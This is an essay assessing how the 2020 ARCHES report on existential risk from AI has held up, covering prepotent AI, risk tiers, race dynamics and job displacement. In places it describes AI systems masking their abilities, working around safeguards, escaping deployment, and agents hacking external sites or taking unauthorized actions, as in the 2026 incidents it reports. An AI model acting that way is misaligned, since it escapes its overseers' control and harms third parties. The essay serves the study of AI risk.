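# How well ARCHES, the 2020 report on existential risk from AI, has held up

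## What the report claimed in 2020

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), is a long technical report on how artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction and what AI researchers might do to prevent it. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Critch recalls in *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* that he wrote a draft in 2018. CHAI's notice, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), is dated 30 May 2020; the report's title page is dated 11 June. Most of the report describes twenty-nine research directions, from making neural networks easier to inspect to helping committees settle disagreements. The opening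 chapters analyze how a catastrophe might come about, and this is the part that can now be checked against six years of events.

In *ARCHES* (2020), Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in extinction risk and wanted to know where technical work might begin. They knew of no other technical research agenda that discussed this risk at length, and they found no direct discussion of it in the five earlier agendas, published between 2014 and 2018, that they compared with their own. Critch called the report "very far from an authoritative or final statement" on its web page.

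ARCHES also disclaimed forecasting. Its scenarios describe what might happen and should be avoided, and it said outright that the AI systems of the time posed no existential risk. Its numbers are either simple estimates or taken from other work. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession, which turns *n* trials without an event into a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next, gives about a 1 percent chance of natural extinction in the coming century. Human activity is therefore the more likely cause if extinction comes soon. For AI, the report quotes a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, even odds that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction.

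ARCHES does not fully keep to this disclaimer. Several of its arguments rely on the word "likely", and it says that personal assistant software "will surely become more prevalent over the coming decade". But it gives no date or probability for any of the hazards, so nobody can score it as they would a forecast.

### Prepotent AI

The central concept is *prepotence*. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

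1. It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
2. No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. Merely changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate and whoever built them. The system could be a single program or an economy full of them. If a system becomes prepotent a year after its launch, they count that moment as the deployment of prepotent AI.

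The second condition is strict enough to exclude a technology that people could switch off but would never agree to switch off. Critch's summary on the *ARCHES* web page is looser, describing prepotent AI as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off by coordinated human effort. The difference matters for cases such as the report's example of an AI system so deeply embedded in food distribution that shutting it down is politically out of the question. That system might meet the looser condition but not the strict one, as long as people could still switch it off if they agreed to.

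ARCHES names three capabilities, among others, that might make an AI technology prepotent. The first is *technological autonomy*, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in original research. Such a technology might build prepotent systems, or expand its own activities until humans could no more contend with it than other animals can with human industry. The second is fast *replication*, in which AI systems copy themselves and consume physical resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. Similarly, a virus that gets past the immune system can kill a large organism without being more intelligent than its host in any sense. The third is *social acumen*, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger point to the Holocaust, which one man's speeches and writings did much to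 bring about.

ARCHES avoided starting from "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The aim was to find the smallest set of abilities that would suffice for an existential risk, and a system does not need to excel in every field to be dangerous. ARCHES also avoided assuming something close to a rational agent pursuing goals, which, on its reading, Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seemed to presuppose. It therefore presented prepotence as a weaker property than superintelligence and one likely to arrive earlier. This description fits replication and social acumen well enough, but it fits technological autonomy rather badly, since outperforming the world's best scientists put together is a higher bar than most definitions of human-level AI.

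### The Human Fragility Argument

Prepotent AI would not necessarily cause human extinction. Critch and Krueger call it *unsurvivable*, or misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. "Misaligned" usually means that a system behaves contrary to somebody's values, but people's values differ, so they define it by extinction, which nearly everyone can agree is bad. Under this definition, a prepotent system that left a few thousand people alive in misery would not count as misaligned. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a sympathetic reader's post on LessWrong, calls the boundary "maybe overly restrictive" for this reason.

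The step from prepotent to unsurvivable is the work of what they call the Human Fragility Argument. It runs as follows.

1. Humans need a narrow range of physical conditions: oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, and air and water free of many poisons. Machines can already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars.
2. Prepotent AI, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale and humans cannot stop it.
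3. Many such changes, if they go on compounding, will eventually break one of the conditions in step 1. Any particular route to disaster is improbable, but there are many routes.
4. So deploying prepotent AI with no effort to make it safe would probably leave the Earth uninhabitable for humans.
5. More and better coordinated effort would lower the risk, though without a rigorous theory of human safety nobody can say by how much.

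Step 3 is a point about probability, and a toy calculation shows both its force and its weakness. Suppose survival depends on ten conditions and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten conditions hold is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35 percent. But they would hardly be independent. A system whose builders took care to preserve the oxygen would probably preserve the water too, and then the odds of survival are much better. (The figures are only an illustration; Critch and Krueger give none.)

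The argument also treats the prepotent system as if it were drawn at random from all possible ones, much as a planet picked at random would be uninhabitable. ARCHES acknowledges that real developers do not draw at random, and that the distribution depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. It leaves open whether moderate care would be enough, citing on one side the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems fail by default, and on the other studies of organizations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. The argument is therefore strongest where nobody is taking care, and it has no bearing on how likely prepotent AI is.

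### Two tiers of risk

How could people make the mistake of deploying something unsurvivable? Critch and Krueger sort the possibilities, their *Tier 1 risks*, by putting a series of questions about the developers:

1. Was there no single team mainly responsible for the technology? Then the case is one of *uncoordinated development*. For example, one group runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the first system acquires the algorithm.
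2. If there was such a team, did it fail to recognize that the technology was or would become prepotent? This is *unrecognized prepotence*. It could happen because a system behaves in ways that mask its abilities, whether through a selection process that favors harmless-looking systems or through learning to work around the safeguards.
3. If the team recognized the prepotence, did it miss the misalignment? This is *unrecognized misalignment*. The team means to do some great and permanent good with the system and overestimates how well it has aligned it.
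4. If the team saw both dangers, did deployment happen without its permission? This is *involuntary deployment*, which covers accidents, theft by hackers or soldiers, and a running system that finds its own way out.
5. Everything left over is *voluntary deployment*, by people who are indifferent to human survival, who hope to threaten their enemies, or whom bad arguments have persuaded.

The list is exhaustive because the last branch covers every case the earlier ones don't. Each case is classified by the first question answered yes, so a team that overlooked both its system's power and its misalignment falls under unrecognized prepotence. The questions are about what people knew and allowed, with little about how the AI works. That is a large part of why the scheme can still be applied to systems ARCHES did not describe.

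*Tier 2 risks* are social conditions that make Tier 1 events more likely. ARCHES lists four, without claiming that the list is complete. In an *unsafe development race*, competing teams take risks that society would consider irresponsible. This directly raises the chance of the first three Tier 1 risks. A race also weakens security, which is hard to get right in a hurry, and might lead a desperate military group to deploy a dangerous system on purpose. *Economic displacement*, in which most people lose the economic power to bid for humanity's survival, leads to uncoordinated development, since no one would be in charge of an economy run by machines. *Enfeeblement*, the weakening of people's minds or bodies through AI, makes every Tier 1 risk except voluntary deployment more likely, because weaker people and institutions manage hazardous technology worse. The fourth condition, *impaired discussion*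 of the risks, would keep people from assessing them together and acting on them.

### Delegation

Critch and Krueger use the word *delegation* for the relationship between people and AI systems. People want something done, such as booking a holiday, and hand the task to one or more systems. They prefer the word to "alignment" partly because it does not require a system to have a point of view, and partly because it is unclear what it would mean to align a system with several people who disagree. They distinguish four kinds of delegation, according to whether one or several humans delegate to one or several systems.

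| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | One traveler asks one AI assistant to book a trip. |
| Single/multi | The traveler uses separate systems for flights, hotels and the budget, and they have to work together. |
| Multi/single | A family shares one assistant, and half of them want the mountains. |
| Multi/multi | Thousands of travelers send their own assistants after the same rooms, and prices move in ways nobody chose. |

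A "single" human can be an institution that is organized well enough to act as one. Most earlier safety research had focused on the first row. ARCHES predicted that success there would quickly lead to the situation in the last row, as others tried to share or copy whatever worked.

### What the report left out

Critch and Krueger deliberately left several topics out of ARCHES without judging them unimportant. They set aside "hazardous deliverables", meaning weapons and other dangerous technologies that people might develop with AI's help, though they thought similar principles of oversight could apply. They excluded futures in which humanity survives but stagnates or goes badly wrong, partly to avoid arguing about what a good future is, and they left global catastrophes short of extinction for readers to work out. They also excluded an extinction that humans could have prevented at every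 point but never did, while granting that this "may be a very important consideration".

The term "language model", meaning a program that learns to predict text, does not appear in ARCHES or its bibliography. Neither do the names of two well-known families of language models already in use by 2020, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT. The nearest passage is in a research direction on inferring what humans believe, where Critch and Krueger warn that a system able to read and understand natural language might gain the knowledge of the whole internet in usable form, which would remove "one of the main barriers to prepotence". They present this as a possible side effect of future research. On 28 May 2020, two days before CHAI's notice, OpenAI researchers posted their paper on GPT-3, a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words and word fragments, mostly from the web.

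GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it. To make such models answer questions and follow instructions, OpenAI had people rank sample answers and then trained the models to produce the kind people preferred. (The report cites the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues that developed this method, but for a different purpose.) The approach led to ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers then connected the models to web browsers, software and other tools, and let them act, look at the result and act again until a task was done. Such systems are now called agents.

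ARCHES defined its terms so that they would still apply if the way AI is built changed, so the omission weakens its hazard analysis less than it would have weakened a forecast. But it does mean that the evidence comes from systems the report does not discuss.

### Three questions for each concern

ARCHES made no forecast that can be marked right or wrong, so each concern has to be checked in stages. Does the condition now exist? If so, does it work by the mechanism Critch and Krueger described? Has it made a Tier 1 event more likely?

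The answers to these questions can differ. AI companies might compete fiercely but spend more on safety than before because customers demand it. In that case there would be a race, but the mechanism would have failed. Or competition might lead companies to cut corners on products that are nowhere near prepotent, which would support the mechanism but leave the third question open.

The third question is the hardest to answer because, by definition, humanity can no longer prevent its own extinction once unsurvivable AI is deployed, so nobody will be able to collect statistics on Tier 1 events. People can observe the same kinds of failure on a smaller scale: developers misjudge what a system can do or how it will behave, or a system gets out without permission. Critch and Krueger thought that many principles of existential safety have present-day analogues, but they warned that a safety technique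 that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones. Inferring large failures from small ones is similarly uncertain.

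## Whether competition has made AI developers take greater risks

ARCHES discusses unsafe development races only briefly. In its scenario, two teams each hope to gain wealth or power by building the more successful AI system, and even a team that knows how hard alignment is might move resources from safety to capability to win. The claim therefore holds only if developers give up safety that they would have kept without rivals, so evidence of rivalry or haste alone would not confirm it.

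To link races to disaster, ARCHES cites a book by Bostrom and a mathematical model he published with two colleagues. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows which assumptions the argument depends on.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams racing to build the first true AI, on the assumption that it would be very powerful. Their model has these parts:

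- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

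They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.42. The other team now has the same reason to cut. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut would no longer raise a team's expected payoff. The winner then has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety.

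In general the equilibrium level of safety in this case is µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and a greater role for skill makes it less so. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
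|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, disaster is least likely in the model when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. When capabilities are public, the stronger team can see exactly how careful it can be without losing the race. If each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), the stronger team's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. AI companies today publish their test scores and are seldom far apart, which is a dangerous combination in the model.

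Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal, however. The first is that there is a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies release new systems several times a year and can recover from coming second. The second is that safety only slows a team down. If customers pay more for a safer system, or the best engineers prefer to work on one, those benefits offset some of the lost speed, and the incentive to cut safety work may shrink or even reverse. The model cannot be used to tell whether this happens, because it leaves those benefits out.

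### Signs that safety gave way

Few people dispute that AI developers are in a race. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The rewards are also large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

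None of this shows that any company sacrificed safety, because a company can move fast and increase its safety work just as fast. Better evidence would be how long companies allow for testing, what they publish about it, and whether they keep their promises.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days, instead of the months they had before, to look for dangerous abilities in new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true, since automation speeds up known tests but helps less in finding problems that nobody thought to test for.

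Safety reports have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, although it had promised such reports for its major releases. This is weaker evidence than the shortened testing, because Google may have done all the tests on time. But a late report deprives outsiders of a chance to object before people start using the model.

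Changes to companies' own rules are more telling, because the companies named competition as a reason. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that dangerous AI systems must have. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The clause still makes one company's safety level depend on another's, much as in the model.

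Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models turned out to have certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, as Axios noted in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. A company founded on concern about safety thus withdrew a promise to stop and cited competition as a reason, which is close to what Critch and Krueger described. However, withdrawing a promise to take a precaution is a smaller step than failing to take it.

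Grades from outside the companies are low but harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In both editions from the second half of 2025, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. Competition might explain those grades, but they might also be low because nobody yet knows what a good plan would contain, in which case a monopoly would have scored no better.

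### The delays of 2026

In the second half of 2026 the leading companies slowed down, which a simple race model would not predict. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) connected the pause to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also found that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the pause with Anthropic's insistence days earlier that its own precautions were good enough for it to continue.

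Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it had paused too. After two incidents it had reported in late July, it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments where it tests its models. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

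Both of these pauses followed failures. The measures that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November are a better test, because he said that no incident had prompted the main one. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

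Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Amodei wrote that the existing filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that it was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

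In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also offered a theory, the "Race to the Top", of why competition might improve safety. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In terms of the race model, a developer then regains part of the competitive advantage it gives up for safety. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, which fits this theory but also fits the less flattering view that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

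The training delay slowed AI down very little, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that wants superintelligence delayed until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). The group's modeling estimates that the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland and his colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low.

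The figure comes from a computer simulation of AI progress in which AI systems do more and more of the research that leads to their successors. The researchers compare when AI reaches a given level with and without a measure, and take the median over a wide spread of outcomes. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes two of the simulation's assumptions, that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year regardless of how fast AI advances, and that AI's judgment about which experiments to run improves quickly as the technology progresses.

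A delay of six weeks shrinks to a few days because research does not stop. Anthropic's staff and existing models can go on running experiments, and whatever they learn will improve the training run when it starts. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give a similar explanation for another measure, a waiting period before a company uses a new model for research: the work carries on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait of this kind. The AI Futures Project's estimates for the various proposals differ widely:

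| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for research that makes AI more capable | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

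The last estimate, from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), is rough and assumes that the cap starts in January 2027.

These numbers measure the effect on when dangerous AI arrives, whereas the race mechanism in ARCHES concerns what a company will sacrifice. Six weeks can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The numbers also leave out what Anthropic does with the time. Better security for the weights, for example, would be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was calling the usual gap a pause. Outsiders will find that hard to rule out unless the company's embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access much like an employee's, can report on it.

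The delays refute a strong version of the race argument, in which competition prevents any developer from slowing down first. They are weaker evidence against the version in ARCHES. By Amodei's account, Anthropic reached the point of training its next model with less security and alignment than it thought the model required, and with filters that lagged behind its products. ARCHES had warned that security is hard to get right in a hurry. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom "is very real", but he rules out stopping, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is the reasoning of a team with high enmity toward at least one rival. He would prefer government limits that bind every company, which would hardly be necessary if the Race to the Top were enough.

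So competition has probably made developers take greater risks than they otherwise would have, though less steadily than the model implies. The most direct evidence is what the companies have said about their own promises. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026. This suggests that they did not feel free to slow down alone, since developers who did would not usually need to ask their competitors to join them.

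### Misuse as the developers' priority

Much of this caution concerns misuse, a danger that ARCHES set aside. Misuse is the reason for Anthropic's hold on releases and at least part of the cyber risk that OpenAI found in Astra. OpenAI's 2025 framework prioritizes three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The first two matter largely because a person could use them to attack others.

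ARCHES' account of races largely applies to misuse too, since a company in a hurry may release a model before its filters are ready. Precautions against misuse are less transferable, because a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon does not protect against an AI system that does harm nobody requested. Misuse is also the danger that companies have the clearest commercial reason to prevent, since a customer's attack can be traced to their product. Anthropic's release hold is therefore good evidence that a developer will forgo revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that it would do so for the risks ARCHES focuses on. The training delay is more relevant to those risks because it was partly about alignment. Cyber skills are relevant to both kinds of risk, as the ability that helps a criminal break into a network could also help an AI system get out of a test environment.

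### AI that speeds up AI research

ARCHES considered AI that outperforms human scientists as one route to prepotence, but its passage on races is about teams of people and does not discuss what happens when the competitors' AI systems start doing the research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI now produces most of the code at the major AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He does not think AI can yet build its successors without people, but he expects that it may be able to soon.

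Anthropic had warned in June that this could happen within two years, and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

The change means that caution slows a company down more. In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's capability is fixed before the race begins. But if a company's newest AI model helps to build the next one, every extra week of testing before staff may use it also slows the research that follows. Suppose a new model makes research 10 percent faster than the old one did. By holding it back for 60 days, the company loses six days of progress at the old speed. If the new model doubles the speed, the company loses 60 days. Companies are therefore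 most tempted to skip the wait when the new model is most powerful, which is also when testing matters most.

Competition can also continue out of public view, because a company can look cautious by withholding a model from the public while its own researchers use it every day. For this reason, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors. How urgent such a rule is depends on how quickly AI learns the parts of research that are hard to check. ronbodkin built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI is slow to learn to tell whether a good test result will prove useful in practice. In that variant, AI able to replace top experts in nearly all office work arrives in February 2029. When ronbodkin assumed faster learning on that one point, the date moved to June 2027.

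## Whether people are losing economic power and skills

If AI comes to do nearly all office work, many people could lose their jobs. Critch and Krueger would consider this only the beginning of economic displacement. They called an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming a bleak prospect for many people, but "not yet a global threat to human survival". Several more things would have to happen before it became one.

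### From lost jobs to lost bargaining power

The mechanism in ARCHES runs as follows.

1. People set up companies that AI systems run by themselves. They may have good motives, such as making finance or supply chains more efficient.
2. These companies outcompete human institutions and replace them.
3. Some of them move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the rest.
4. Between them, the companies can now sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans have nothing that the companies need, so they lose the bargaining power that came from trade.
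5. The machine economy's waste or its use of resources makes the Earth unlivable, by the Human Fragility Argument, unless the leading companies agree to look after people who can offer nothing in return.

Nobody is responsible for making the economy as a whole safe, which is why ARCHES counts the outcome as uncoordinated development.

Unemployment figures are a poor measure of whether people are losing economic power. Even if nine in ten workers lost their jobs, the rest could stop the machine economy by going on strike if they still ran the power stations. Low unemployment would not be entirely reassuring, because in some economic models wages rise while AI takes over most tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones.

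Step 4 also has a gap, because trade is only one source of human power. A government can tax a company or cut off its electricity whether or not the company needs human customers. By ARCHES' definition, a machine economy is not prepotent as long as some group of people could stop it if they agreed to.

### How the authors developed the idea

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger later co-wrote, helps to fill this gap. It argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. A state that depends on its citizens' labor has to keep them educated and reasonably content, but it would have much less reason to care what they want if it could live on taxes from AI companies' profits. Those companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, so people would lose political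 power along with their economic power, even if no AI system seized control.

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, thanks to shares or a basic income, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Two figures in the paper would make better warning signs than unemployment: workers' share of US national income, which has been about 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending's share, which is around 70 percent.

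Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough test of the political part of the argument. Many are autocracies, as the argument would predict, but Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on what countries do beforehand.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch estimated an 85 percent chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He assigned 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first systems with general, human-like abilities, and 50 to people gradually handing over the Earth to such systems afterwards. He expected most of the risk from this gradual handover to fall between 2030 and 2040. These figures imply that if humanity survives the arrival of these systems, it still has a 77 percent chance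 of dying out (50 divided by 65). The numbers are best read as one experienced researcher's judgment, since Critch did not derive them from a model.

Critch's account of the mechanism had also changed. In ARCHES, humanity can be replaced without anyone wanting it. By 2024, Critch expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to accept humanity's replacement and to gain power by going along with it. He said he had talked to hundreds of colleagues and thought that more than 1 percent of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10 percent, already felt this way, though this was an informal sample. On his newer account, making AI obedient would not solve the problem if it obeyed people who did not mind human extinction. Critch proposed strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as farming, education and health care, and he co-founded a health care company.

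Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect society to change more slowly. They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will set the pace of that change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Two of them had compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

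The disagreement is largely about whether competition can remove such obstacles. Kulveit and colleagues think companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a company that hands everything to AI will still have to wait for the same regulators and customers as its rivals. Slow change would count against Critch's expectation for the 2030s, but it would not refute ARCHES, which gives no dates.

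### What has happened to jobs

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among young workers in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

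Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people tend to delegate tasks to AI, which makes AI a plausible cause.

Education complicates this explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. When the economists adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and working from home, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI. But AI could also be affecting graduates in particular, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.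 Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their results as proof that AI caused the decline.

Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which employers adopted AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who did not use chatbots. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on both was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. Denmark had also lost early-career jobs in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut them more than other workplaces had.

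This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that a firm adopts a chatbot and then needs fewer juniors. It is not conclusive, because the Danish records end 18 months before the American ones and largely predate AI agents. Comparing firms also misses any effect common to all of them. If employers stopped training beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, firms without chatbots might cut back as much as firms with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts such early cuts, with firms and individuals investing less in a skill once they expect machines to acquire it.

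Neither study shows people losing the ability to bargain with machines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had not adjusted the way employment had, and Danish workers reported new tasks such as checking AI output. There are signs of the precursor to ARCHES' step 1, the replacement of some human labor, but the mechanism ARCHES describes requires AI-run companies that need no people.

### Why people are still needed

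AI has gone furthest in software, but people still slow production there. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, saved 180 percent more batches of code changes, worked on 50 percent more projects, and put out only 30 percent more finished releases.

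Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that comes after the code is written, such as reviewing it and deciding what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let *A* be AI's output, *H* human effort, and give them equal weight:

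output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* are given equal weights for illustration, output is 1 when both are 1. Doubling *A* raises output to 1.21, and even infinite AI work raises it only to 1.26. As long as production works like this, the people whose work limits output keep a good deal of bargaining power. But this limit reflects the tools of 2022 to 2026, and it will move or disappear if AI learns to review code and manage releases well enough for companies to trust it.

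Customer demand is another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of them. A machine economy like the one ARCHES describes would not face this limit, because its companies would sell to one another.

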